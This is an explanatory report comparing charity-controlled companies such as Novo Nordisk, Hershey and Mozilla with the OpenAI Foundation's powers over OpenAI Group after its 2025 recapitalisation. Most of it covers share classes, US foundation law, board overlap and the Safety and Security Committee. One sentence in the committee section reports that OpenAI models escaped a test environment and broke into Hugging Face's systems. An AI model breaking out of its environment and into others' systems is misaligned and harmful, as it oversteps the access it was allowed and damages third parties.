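# Foundation-owned companies such as Mozilla and Novo Nordisk as comparisons for OpenAI

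## What is a foundation-owned company, and why would a charity control one?

A foundation-owned company is a business that a charity controls. The charity may be a foundation, a trust or another nonprofit body, and it has enough votes to choose the company's directors. It is the company's charitable owner, whatever its share of the profits. In most respects the company is ordinary, and it competes with rivals that have no charitable owner. Well-known examples are the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, the Danish brewer Carlsberg, the Swiss watchmaker Rolex, the American chocolate company Hershey, and Mozilla, the American maker of the Firefox web browser.

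A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, also controls the AI developer OpenAI. Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must balance against shareholders' interests. The Foundation controls it through special Class N shares that let it appoint directors. It owns only about 26% of the company, according to a Financial Times article quoted in *Enterprise Foundations* by the law professor Darryll Jones. Charities have held this kind of power over companies for more than a century, and their record is evidence of whether a charity will use it to make a company give up profit.

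### Votes and money

A share in a company normally gives its holder voting rights and an equity stake. Voting rights are the power to elect and remove directors and approve major changes. An equity stake is a claim on part of the company's value and dividends. If all shares are alike, the holder of 28% of the shares has 28% of the votes. Many foundation-owned companies instead have two classes of shares. The charity keeps the class with more votes per share, and outside investors buy the class with fewer.

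Novo Nordisk is the standard example of a foundation-owned company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has 28% of the equity and 77% of the votes, according to Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). Such a split can arise when some shares carry more votes than others. For example, a company might have 100 shares of equal value, 24 with ten votes each and 76 with one vote each, for a total of 316 votes. If a foundation held all 24 ten-vote shares and four of the others, it would have 28% of the equity and 244 votes, or 77%. It would receive $28 million of a $100 million dividend, and outside investors would receive $72 million. But an investor who bought all the other shares would still have only 72 of the 316 votes.

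Losses are divided in the same way when the foundation puts its purpose ahead of profit. If it makes the company turn down a project worth $100 million, the foundation bears $28 million of the loss and the other shareholders bear $72 million. A charity with a small equity stake can therefore pursue its purpose largely at the other shareholders' expense, which gives them a reason to resist. The charity also loses $28 million that it might have spent on research grants or schools.

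Eldar and Ørberg's figures for other companies run from a bare majority of the votes to full ownership:

| Company | Charitable owner | Votes | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | 77% | 28% |
| Carlsberg | Carlsberg Foundation | 76% | 29% |
| Maersk (shipping) | A.P. Møller Foundation | 51% | 41% |
| Lundbeck (medicines) | Lundbeck Foundation | about 70% | about 70% |
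| Rolex | Hans Wilsdorf Foundation | 100% | 100% |
| Mozilla | Mozilla Foundation | 100% | 100% |

Some founders have separated voting rights from rights to profits. At the American clothing company Patagonia, a trust holds all the votes and a separate nonprofit has the right to 98% of the profits. At the British coffee company Cafédirect, a nonprofit holds a "golden share", which lets it veto changes that would compromise the company's commitment to fair trade.

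A charitable owner differs from a controlling family because it is bound by the non-distribution constraint. A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but it may not pay it out to the founders, directors or managers who run it. A foundation's board must therefore spend its dividends on the purpose in the foundation's charter, while a family can spend them on itself. The rule removes one motive for pursuing profit, but board members may still pursue it because they enjoy overseeing a large company or want a bigger endowment for its own sake.

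The constraint also helps explain why a charity would control a company. A nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself, because shareholders expect part of the profit. If its work needs a lot of capital, it has to put that work into a company that can take investors' money. A charity could also lose its tax exemption by running a highly commercial business directly, so it places the business in a subsidiary.

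### Two models, and what goes wrong in each

It is still odd for a charity to keep most of its wealth in one firm. American foundations have a legal duty of prudence, which normally means spreading investments widely to reduce risk. Eldar and Ørberg explain this by dividing charitable owners into two kinds according to what they want from the company.

In the income-generating model, the charity controls the company mainly to earn money for its charitable work. The company tries to maximise profit, as its competitors do, and the charity spends the dividends on that work. Eldar and Ørberg put Novo Nordisk and Hershey in this category. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for medical research and humanitarian work, and Hershey's profits support the Milton Hershey School, which gives free education and care to children in need. For both, they list the company's own social mission as "None".

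One explanation for why a foundation would concentrate its holdings in one company is that the company can provide steady income. A strong consumer brand or a patented medicine sells even in bad years, and a controlling owner can have the company pay a dividend when the charity needs money. A foundation with small stakes in hundreds of firms has no such influence, and in a slump it may have to sell shares at low prices. Novo Nordisk's market value fell substantially in 2024, but its net profit rose by 21%, so its foundation could still draw on dividends.

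This is plausible for the companies on their list, but the list consists largely of companies that have done well, and a charity whose company had failed would be unlikely to appear on it. A single firm can also collapse in a way that a broad portfolio cannot. Some foundations never chose to keep their money in one company. The charters of the Carl Zeiss Foundation in Germany and the Carlsberg Foundation in Denmark require them to run particular businesses, so the founder's wishes explain their ownership better than any theory about steady cash.

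In the socially oriented model, the business itself is meant to serve the charity's purpose, and the charity controls it to keep it doing so. Some of these companies deal with people whom ordinary firms turn away. Greyston Bakery in New York, owned by the Greyston Foundation, hires people without interviews, applications or background checks, so it employs former prisoners and others with long gaps in employment. Other companies supply public goods, which are benefits that are hard to charge for, such as higher environmental or safety standards than the law requires. Eldar and Ørberg place Mozilla in this model because its foundation's purpose is an open, accessible and secure internet, and the company's products are supposed to bring that about. They also include OpenAI as it was before October 2025.

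The categories overlap. Patagonia appears in both because it makes clothes under strict environmental standards and sends its profits to conservation. Mozilla's profits also support its foundation's work, so placing it in only one category is a judgement about which purpose comes first.

Each model can fail in a different way. A charity that owns a company for income is prone to nonprofit mission drift, in which it neglects its purpose, for instance by building up the company instead of giving money away. This was once a serious problem in Denmark. In a government survey of Danish foundations that controlled businesses, 64.4% had made no distributions in 1982, and 78% of the income that year went to consolidation. Danish regulators later handled a case in which a foundation owned all the shares of a company, and only 6% of the surplus had been distributed, half of it for something other than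 the foundation's stated purposes. The foundation cited the needs of the business and the company's own donations. The regulators replied that it should have used its power as shareholder to get more money out of the company.

The danger in the socially oriented model is for-profit mission drift, in which the company pursues profit at the expense of its purpose. A lender set up for poor borrowers might turn to richer ones, or a fair-trade buyer to large, established farms. The temptation is constant because serving the purpose costs money. Mission drift is also harder to detect than hoarding, because accounts show how much of a surplus a foundation gave away but not whether a browser has made the internet more open or an AI system was developed responsibly. Eldar and Ørberg think the danger is greatest where outside investors supply the capital.

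Some scholars reject this sharp division. Colin Mayer, a British economist, presents foundation-owned companies in general as more purposeful than other businesses. Eldar and Ørberg answer that such accounts confuse the foundation's purpose with the company's, and that a foundation can be devoted to science while the brewery it owns simply sells beer. This matters for any comparison with OpenAI because, if they are right, an ambitious grants programme at Novo Nordisk's owner is no evidence that Novo Nordisk behaves differently from other drug companies.

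### Why the form is common in Denmark and Germany and rare in the United States

Several European countries have a legal form called an enterprise foundation, or industrial foundation, which is a charitable owner that the law expressly allows to control a company. Nobody owns the foundation. A founder typically gives it shares in the business and writes two aims into its charter, a charitable one and the running of the company. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it still controls Carlsberg. Ten of the 14 European income-generating companies in Eldar and Ørberg's sample are Danish or German, which fits the usual view that foundation-owned companies are concentrated in those countries.

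The law in these countries is permissive about control but stricter about money. The company must produce a reasonable income for the foundation, and the foundation must spend a reasonable amount on its charitable purpose. Public authorities supervise the foundations and can remove board members who neglect these duties. Denmark also requires at least a third of the board to be independent of the founder and the founder's family, whereas in Germany a founder may be the sole board member. Founders have good reason to use the form if they want their company to stay independent after they die, and perhaps to stay involved in it until then.

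Neither country's authorities may overrule the company's business decisions, and the company needs no charitable purpose of its own. Jones says harshly that what matters in Europe is where the income goes, and that a charitable parent may be as ruthless as any capitalist in earning it. European law therefore protects fairly well against hoarding, but much less against a company that neglects its social purpose.

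In 1969, the United States limited how much of a business a foundation could own. Before then, a rich family could give shares to a foundation, take a tax deduction, and keep using the money. *The Lesser Foundation Excise Taxes* (Schmalbeck, 2019) describes foundations that lent money to family members, traded property with them and let them use the foundation's buildings. A Treasury report described the abuses in 1965, and Congress responded with the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Besides limiting business ownership, the Act introduced a minimum yearly payout and barred almost all dealings between a foundation and its donors.

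The excess business holdings rule limits how much of a company a private foundation may own. Private foundations are charities that get most of their money from one donor or a few. Under the Internal Revenue Code, a private foundation may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its donors, their families and its own managers hold. If the donor's family has 15% of the votes, the foundation may have 5%. The foundation may hold 2% in any case, and the ceiling rises to 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company.

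A foundation that exceeds the limit owes a tax of 10% of the excess, and a further 200% if it has not sold the excess by the deadline. On an excess worth $1 billion, that is $100 million followed by $2 billion, so in practice the tax works as a ban. An American private foundation with 77% of the votes, like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, would have to part with shares carrying at least 57% of the votes. It would normally have five years to do so after receiving the shares as a gift or bequest, and could get five more if the gift was unusually large and complicated.

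The Treasury wanted the limit because it feared that charity-owned businesses would compete unfairly, that foundation managers would become absorbed in running companies, and that families would use foundations to keep control while the company paid little to charity. Schmalbeck finds these reasons weak and thinks the rule does harm. He points out that a company owned by a charity pays corporate income tax like any other, and that the payout rule and the ban on insider dealing already address the worst abuses. Large foundations, which hold most foundation money, also tend to keep their investment staff separate from their grant-making staff.

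Denmark's experience gives Schmalbeck some support. Danish foundations were hoarding on a large scale in 1982, and in 1984 Denmark passed a law that regulated foundations but still allowed them to control companies. Eldar and Ørberg think supervision has since largely solved the problem. Schmalbeck has a weaker answer to the fear that managers will become absorbed in the business, and he concedes that he cannot conclusively refute it. A separate grants department does not stop a foundation's board from caring more about the company than about the charity.

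For almost 50 years, a private foundation could not remain the sole owner of an operating business, except during transition periods that Congress allowed. The rule changed because of Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to a foundation in his will. The foundation had until November 2018 to sell or pay the 200% tax. According to Nonprofit Quarterly (2018), President Trump signed an exception into law on February 9, 2018, just after the foundation announced that $500 million had gone to charity over 35 years.

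The Newman's Own exception is narrow. The foundation must hold all the voting stock and must not have bought any of its stake. Within 120 days of the end of each year, the company must give the foundation its net operating income, after setting aside a reasonable reserve for business needs. No major donor or member of a donor's family may work for the company or sit on its board. Most of the foundation's directors must be neither directors nor officers of the company. Tax specialists writing in Bloomberg Tax think other foundations may be unable to meet these conditions. OpenAI's charity could not meet them, because the company has outside shareholders and, according to the Financial Times article that Jones quotes, the two boards are mostly the same people.

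OpenAI's charity does not need the exception, because it is a public charity, not a private foundation. Public charities include hospitals, universities and organisations with broad sources of funding. Congress left them outside the excess business holdings rule because it assumed that donors were less likely to use them for private ends. OpenAI's original nonprofit qualified because its money came from enough different sources. Mozilla's owner is also a public charity. A public charity may therefore control one of the world's most valuable companies, sell shares in it to investors and face no fixed duty to pay money out, while a private foundation that owns a food company must satisfy a page of conditions. The main supervisors of public charities are the federal tax agency, which looks chiefly at tax compliance, and each state's attorney general, who can take charities to court. Eldar and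 Ørberg regard enforcement by both as weak.

Hershey's position is less clear-cut. Its controlling trust is a supporting organisation, a charity that exists to support another one, in this case the Milton Hershey School. Eldar and Ørberg conclude that the private foundation rules therefore do not apply to it. Supporting organisations were generally exempt from those rules until 2006, when Congress extended the excess business holdings rule to some of them, mostly those with looser ties to the charities they support. Congress also made an exception for certain shares that such an organisation has held since November 2005 for the benefit of the community, at the direction of a state attorney general. Whether the trust is free to keep control therefore depends on which type of supporting organisation it is, or on whether an exception applies.

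### Control and restraint

A charity that can elect the board has control. Whether it ever uses that control against profit is a separate matter, and restraint is the word for it. A charitable owner has restrained its company when all of the following are true:

- The owner acted, or credibly threatened to act.
- The company gave up money or changed course as a result.
- The reason was the charity's purpose.

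Many impressive uses of power fail this test. A foundation that replaces a chief executive because sales are weak has shown control, but it acted to make the company more profitable. A foundation that spends its dividends on hospitals may do a great deal of good, but the company would have paid the same dividends to any other shareholder. If managers drop a lucrative product on their own initiative, the company has shown scruples, but its owner hasn't acted. When an attorney general or a court blocks a decision, the restraint comes from outside the foundation.

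A foundation's motives are hard to judge because its board can usually give both a commercial and a charitable reason for the same decision. A useful check is whether an owner interested only in long-run profit would have done the same. Such an owner might also refuse a takeover bid if it expected the shares to be worth more later. A foundation shows restraint when it believes a bid is generous but refuses it because the buyer would abandon the charity's purpose.

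The test will also miss some cases, because managers may never propose what they know their owner would forbid, and a private warning may leave no record. A lack of known examples is therefore weaker evidence than a documented refusal.

Novo Nordisk's and Hershey's owners hold their companies mainly for the income, and could fulfil that role without ever restraining the business. A socially oriented owner such as Mozilla's has control in order to keep the company to its purpose, so it can't justify never restraining the business on the same grounds.

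## What powers does the OpenAI Foundation hold over OpenAI?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, which it controlled directly until October 2025. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission above everything else, according to a May 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology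 excluded AGI, which the nonprofit was supposed to govern. The nonprofit's board could also dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and a separate nonprofit would fund charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had only the rights of a minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise the charity and could have challenged the plan in court. In May 2025, the nonprofit's board decided to keep control. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the board had first consulted civic leaders and officials from both states. The decision followed "engagement and prompting"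 by the two attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### The October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed its new structure on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with the same mission. In this recapitalisation, the owners exchanged their old claims on the business for ordinary shares, with no cap on what investors can earn. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings at closing as 26% for the Foundation, about 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. The Foundation's percentage falls whenever the company sells new shares to others.

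The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. The warrant pays out only if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the further the price has risen, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have given the Foundation more than half of the company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better. That is true, but the Foundation's 26% stake already gives it a similar reason.

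The OpenAI Foundation's equity stake is about the same size as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's, so other shareholders would bear most of the cost of any restraint, as at Novo Nordisk. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation's extra votes are attached to shares that also carry a claim on profits, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's control comes from Class N shares, which are separate from its ordinary shares. It could therefore sell its entire equity stake and still control the board, as Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. It would then have no money at stake when it restrained the company.

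### Appointing and removing directors

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the powers attached to the Foundation's Class N shares. The most important is the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Microsoft cannot appoint any, even though its equity stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's at closing.

The Foundation can also remove directors, but neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's list of commitments calls this power "sole", because shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created the company, lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

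Such a vote would be hard to win with the stakes held at closing. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining 74% would have to support removal to reach the required 66.7%. That would be impossible without Microsoft, because the other shareholders together hold only 47%.

Even if shareholders won a vote to remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement. On a board of nine, shareholders could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation could appoint three more people with the same views. Shareholders therefore cannot put their own candidates on the board. They can still threaten to remove a director who puts the mission ahead of returns, which is why Not For Private Gain argues that the removal rule weakens the Foundation's control.

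The Foundation does not directly choose the chief executive. Under bylaws that OpenAI Group adopted in October 2025, dismissing the chief executive requires the votes of two-thirds of the directors who are not employees. Previously, it required only a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, made this comparison, which appears in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). If Altman were the only employee on a board of nine, six of the other eight directors would have to vote against him, so three could keep him in office. The Foundation could get around this by first replacing those three, but that would take longer than a single vote and would be obvious to everyone in advance.

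### Changes that need the Foundation's approval

Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change the mission in its certificate of incorporation
- sell its material assets or agree to a "deemed liquidation event", which in company charters usually means a merger or a change of control
- create new shares that can vote on the election of directors
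- issue more Class N shares
- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares.

The rule on new voting shares exempts Class B shares, which OpenAI Group may issue for acquisitions and similar deals. The memorandum does not explain what voting rights those shares carry.

These approval rights make it very hard for anyone to take over OpenAI or rewrite its purpose against the Foundation's wishes, but they give the Foundation much less say in how the company runs. They do not cover products, prices, budgets, government contracts or lobbying. If the Foundation disliked a decision in one of these areas that was not a safety matter, its main remedy would be to replace the directors. Before October 2025, the nonprofit was responsible for managing the whole business.

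The Foundation can also require OpenAI Group to give it, free of charge, the staff, research, AI models and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, the Foundation could use this right to obtain its own team of engineers to check the company's safety work.

### The rule for safety and security

OpenAI Group's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. On other issues, they may balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as a public benefit corporation's directors normally do. For example, if delaying a model would cost shareholders $1 billion, the directors may weigh that loss when the reason for the delay is commercial but must ignore it when the reason is safety.

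The rule is stricter than anything in an ordinary public benefit corporation, but it doesn't stop directors from considering money altogether. It excludes shareholders' gains as a reason for a decision. But OpenAI argues that it needs capital to pursue its mission, so a director could still argue that a costly delay harms the mission by leaving less money for research or letting a less careful rival get ahead.

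The Foundation's second safeguard is its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and at first it made recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It now has much more power under the memorandum, which requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand precautions and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

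The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and cannot be a director of OpenAI Group. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about AI safety and security.

The scope of the approval right is unclear because neither the memorandum nor the certificate defines "safety and security". A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's original powers, and the contract with OpenAI Group sets out its approval right. OpenAI had published neither document by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed its compliance, although the memorandum entitles California's attorney general to a copy of the contract. The public therefore cannot tell whether, for example, the committee must approve a contract with the Pentagon.

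It is also unclear whether the committee can stop the company from training or testing a model. The memorandum gives it oversight of development and deployment, but mentions halting only releases. This matters because models can do damage before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

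If OpenAI Group ignored the safety rule, outsiders would have few ways to enforce it. Normally only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. The attorneys general can act through the Foundation, because its directors have a legal duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain interprets the terms as meaning they could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept directors who were undermining the mission. But they would first have to learn of the problem, and OpenAI's officers supply much of their information. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year.

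### The same people on both boards

At closing, every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of OpenAI Group. OpenAI says this keeps the mission and commercial success moving together and avoids "fragmented governance". It also means that most of the people who are supposed to supervise the company's board sit on it. They owe their loyalty to the mission and the public as Foundation directors, but as company directors they must also consider shareholders, except on safety and security.

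The attorneys general required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. They also required that, within a year of the recapitalisation, one more director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board.

The overlap between the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's board grew for most of 2026. In July, two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. Both banks are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. In September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI standards for the US government, to its board. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee, but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

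Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement, which is for two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, this means someone who was already a director in October 2025, so an existing director would have to leave the company's board. Christiano was a new director, and his appointment did not change the number of people who sit on both boards.

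OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors in mid-2026. Later appointments bring the total to 11, if nobody has left, and nine also sit on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano can argue and vote against the other nine directors but cannot outvote them. The two have more influence on the Safety and Security Committee, which is smaller and can act without the full board.

### Notice to the attorneys general, and giving up control

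The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Delaware also gets advance notice of major governance changes. California's attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. If the notice leaves out required information, it does not count as filed.

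This right to know does not include a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI to back down or go to court. Three weeks is little time to prepare a case about a company this size, although the offices already know OpenAI well. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into the company.

The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Foundation's Class N shares altogether. The Foundation keeps its sole power to appoint directors and its approval rights over major changes only while it holds the shares, so a single board decision could end most of the control described above. Giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control and trigger the 21 days' notice, but the memorandum does not define "change of control".

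Unlike the Carlsberg Foundation, the OpenAI Foundation has no duty to run a particular business, only a general duty to pursue its mission. Its directors would have to justify giving up control of OpenAI as good for the mission, and an attorney general could challenge a weak justification. Most of the directors making that decision would also be directors of OpenAI.

### The case for the structure and the case against it

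Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, defended the design in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) on the day the recapitalisation closed. He wrote that the nonprofit is still in control and now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The Foundation has more money to spend when the business does better. Taylor also argued that no other AI company gives its mission such strong representation in its governance. OpenAI adds that ordinary shares make it easier to raise capital and keep talented staff.

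Taylor's point about resources is fair. Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly had about 2% of the equity, plus a claim on profits above the caps that might never have been worth anything. It now has a large stake it can sell. Taylor's argument is weaker on control because it relies on the mission and the business advancing together, and a charity needs control mainly for when they conflict. A Foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI's share price also has more to lose by holding the company back.

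Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new structure a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal, which would have removed the charity's control and most of the attorneys general's oversight, but a loss for the public compared with the structure in place from 2019 to 2025. The mission used to come first in every decision, but now does so only in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit has also lost its right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI.

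OpenAI Group had to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. But the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain doubts that it is legally binding.

The campaign's most serious criticism is that the boards overlap. If most Foundation directors are loyal first to the company, the Class N shares protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft and do little for the mission. There is some evidence that OpenAI saw this use for them. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unwanted takeover bid from Musk. Company founders often keep special shares for the same purpose. Blocking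 a takeover just to keep the current directors in place would show that the Foundation has control over the company, but not that it uses that control to restrain it.

Both sides largely agree on what the Foundation can legally do, but they disagree about whether directors who serve on both boards will use those powers when doing so would hurt the company. The Foundation's formal powers are stronger than those of many controlling shareholders, because no number of ordinary shares carries the right to appoint OpenAI's board. Its position is weakened by having very few directors who are independent of the company.

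### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI is still private. It filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). It has since delayed the expected listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (December 1, 2026). Meanwhile, it is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, and has cut its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected.

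The memorandum does not end the Foundation's powers when OpenAI lists. The Class N rights last as long as the Foundation holds the shares, and OpenAI Group can apparently sell ordinary shares to the public without changing them. If bankers or investors wanted weaker Class N rights, or new shares that could vote on the election of directors, the Foundation would have to approve the change. For weaker Class N rights, it would also have to notify the attorneys general. A listing could therefore reduce these powers only with the Foundation's consent. But by September 2026 OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing, and Not For Private Gain asked it to confirm this in its first annual report on the mission.

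A listing would also dilute the Foundation's equity stake, making it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If new shares cut the stake from 26% to 20%, a removal vote would need about 83% of everyone else's shares instead of 90%. Shareholders could still remove at most a third of the board in 12 months, and the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition of more than 50 organisations campaigned over the restructuring, want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses these arrangements. They warn that many investors will not realise that a charity controls the company and has a legal duty to put its mission ahead of the share price. The prospectus a company publishes before it lists normally describes the rights of each class of shares, so the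 listing may also reveal what voting rights the Class B shares carry.

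## Did the Mozilla Foundation keep its company to its mission?

Of the well-known foundation-owned companies, Mozilla has the purpose most like OpenAI's, because its technology is itself meant to serve the public. The Mozilla Foundation, a charity, also owns the whole company, so no outside investor can resist when the mission costs money. If charitable ownership can hold a company to its mission, it ought to do so at Mozilla.

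### Why the charity set up a taxable company

The Mozilla project began in 1998 at Netscape, which published its browser's code for anyone to use and change. In July 2003 the project got its own charity, the Mozilla Foundation, with start-up support from Netscape, by then a division of America Online. The foundation said it was created because a California nonprofit could outlast individual volunteers, accept gifts of money and code, and limit legal risk.

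Firefox 1.0 came out in November 2004 and soon became commercially valuable. Search engines pay browser makers for their users' searches because search pages carry advertising. The Foundation wanted this income but did not know how much of it a charity could safely pursue. Mitchell Baker explained in *Organizing the Mozilla Project* (2005) that nonprofit law was still developing in this area. Mozilla's leaders could not tell which commercial relationships suited a charity or how to structure them.

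In August 2005 the Foundation created the Mozilla Corporation, a wholly owned subsidiary that pays tax like any other company. Frank Hecker explained in *The Mozilla Foundation reorganization* (2005) that a taxable company had more freedom to make business deals than a second tax-exempt body would have had. The income would support the Foundation's goals, and Firefox would stay free and open source, so anyone could read and reuse its code. The Mozilla Foundation (2005) described the company as serving its parent's public-benefit goals.

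Many of Firefox's volunteer programmers were wary. To reassure them, the Foundation promised to keep ownership and control of the company and to put all profits back into its projects, InformationWeek reported. It had no plans for outside shareholders, stock options or dividends.

The legal worry proved justified when the US Internal Revenue Service later challenged the Foundation's tax treatment of search income from 2004 and 2005. The Foundation settled in 2012 for about $1.5 million, a small sum compared with what Google was by then paying the Corporation each year.

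### Who sits on each board

For much of Mozilla's history, Baker led both the charity and the company. She was the Corporation's first chief executive and chaired the Foundation. She became the Corporation's chief executive again in 2020 and stepped down in February 2024 to focus on AI and internet safety as the Foundation's chair, according to Brady (2024), in *Mozilla names new CEO as it doubles down on data privacy*. For about four years, the Foundation's board would have had to overrule its own chair to overrule the company's chief executive.

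Baker left both boards in early 2025, and Mozilla gave them separate chairs. Nicole Wong, a privacy lawyer who had worked at Google, Twitter and the White House, became chair of the Foundation's board. Kerry Cooper, a former Walmart.com executive, became chair of the Corporation's. In December 2025 Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who ran Firefox, became the Corporation's chief executive. His interim predecessor, Laura Chambers, returned to the Corporation's board alongside Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025). Surman is also one of the Foundation's six directors.

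In June 2026 Mozilla put a second charity, Mozilla.org, between the Foundation and its companies. Mozilla says that Mozilla.org now owns the operating companies and the trademarks, sets strategy and allocates money. The Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's directors and remains the group's grant-maker. Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we* presents the change as a way to coordinate a group that had grown to include an email company, an AI start-up, a data-sharing platform and a venture fund.

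The Foundation now controls the Corporation indirectly and has to work through Mozilla.org's board to replace the Corporation's directors. That should be easy at present, because five of the board's nine members are Foundation directors. Cooper is among the other four. Surman's position is the weaker point, because he runs Mozilla.org as its president and, as a Foundation director, also has a say in choosing most of the board that supervises him. His chief operating officer and chief technology officer both sat on the Foundation's board before they took those jobs.

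Even so, Mozilla's boards overlap less than OpenAI's, where nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Most of the Mozilla Foundation's directors have careers in charities, universities or public policy, and together they could outvote Surman.

### How money reaches the charity

Until 2026 the Foundation owned the Mozilla trademarks, and the companies paid it royalties. These came to $18.6 million in 2023, according to Mozilla, compared with $7.8 million from donations, grants and government funding. The Foundation now receives an annual operating grant from Mozilla.org instead. Mozilla.org, which also manages the companies, therefore decides the Foundation's budget, although the Foundation appoints most of the people who make that decision.

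The $18.6 million was less than 3% of the group's revenue. If a charity owned a company for income, such a small share might be a sign of hoarding. But Eldar and Ørberg do not expect large payments in the socially oriented model, because the charity should normally reinvest the profits in the business. By that standard, the Foundation can defend taking little money only if the Corporation spends the rest on something that serves the mission.

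Mozilla also holds more than $1.2 billion in assets, according to Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral*, about twice its 2022 revenue of $593 million. Mozilla says the Corporation's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, has increased its reserves by more than 40% since he joined. A company with one dominant customer has good reason to save, but Mozilla's savings do not produce nearly enough income to replace that customer's payments.

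### Dependence on Google

Mozilla's main customer is Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Search royalties made up 92% of Mozilla's revenue in 2006 (about $62 million of $67 million), about 98% in 2014, 86% in 2022 and 76% in 2023.

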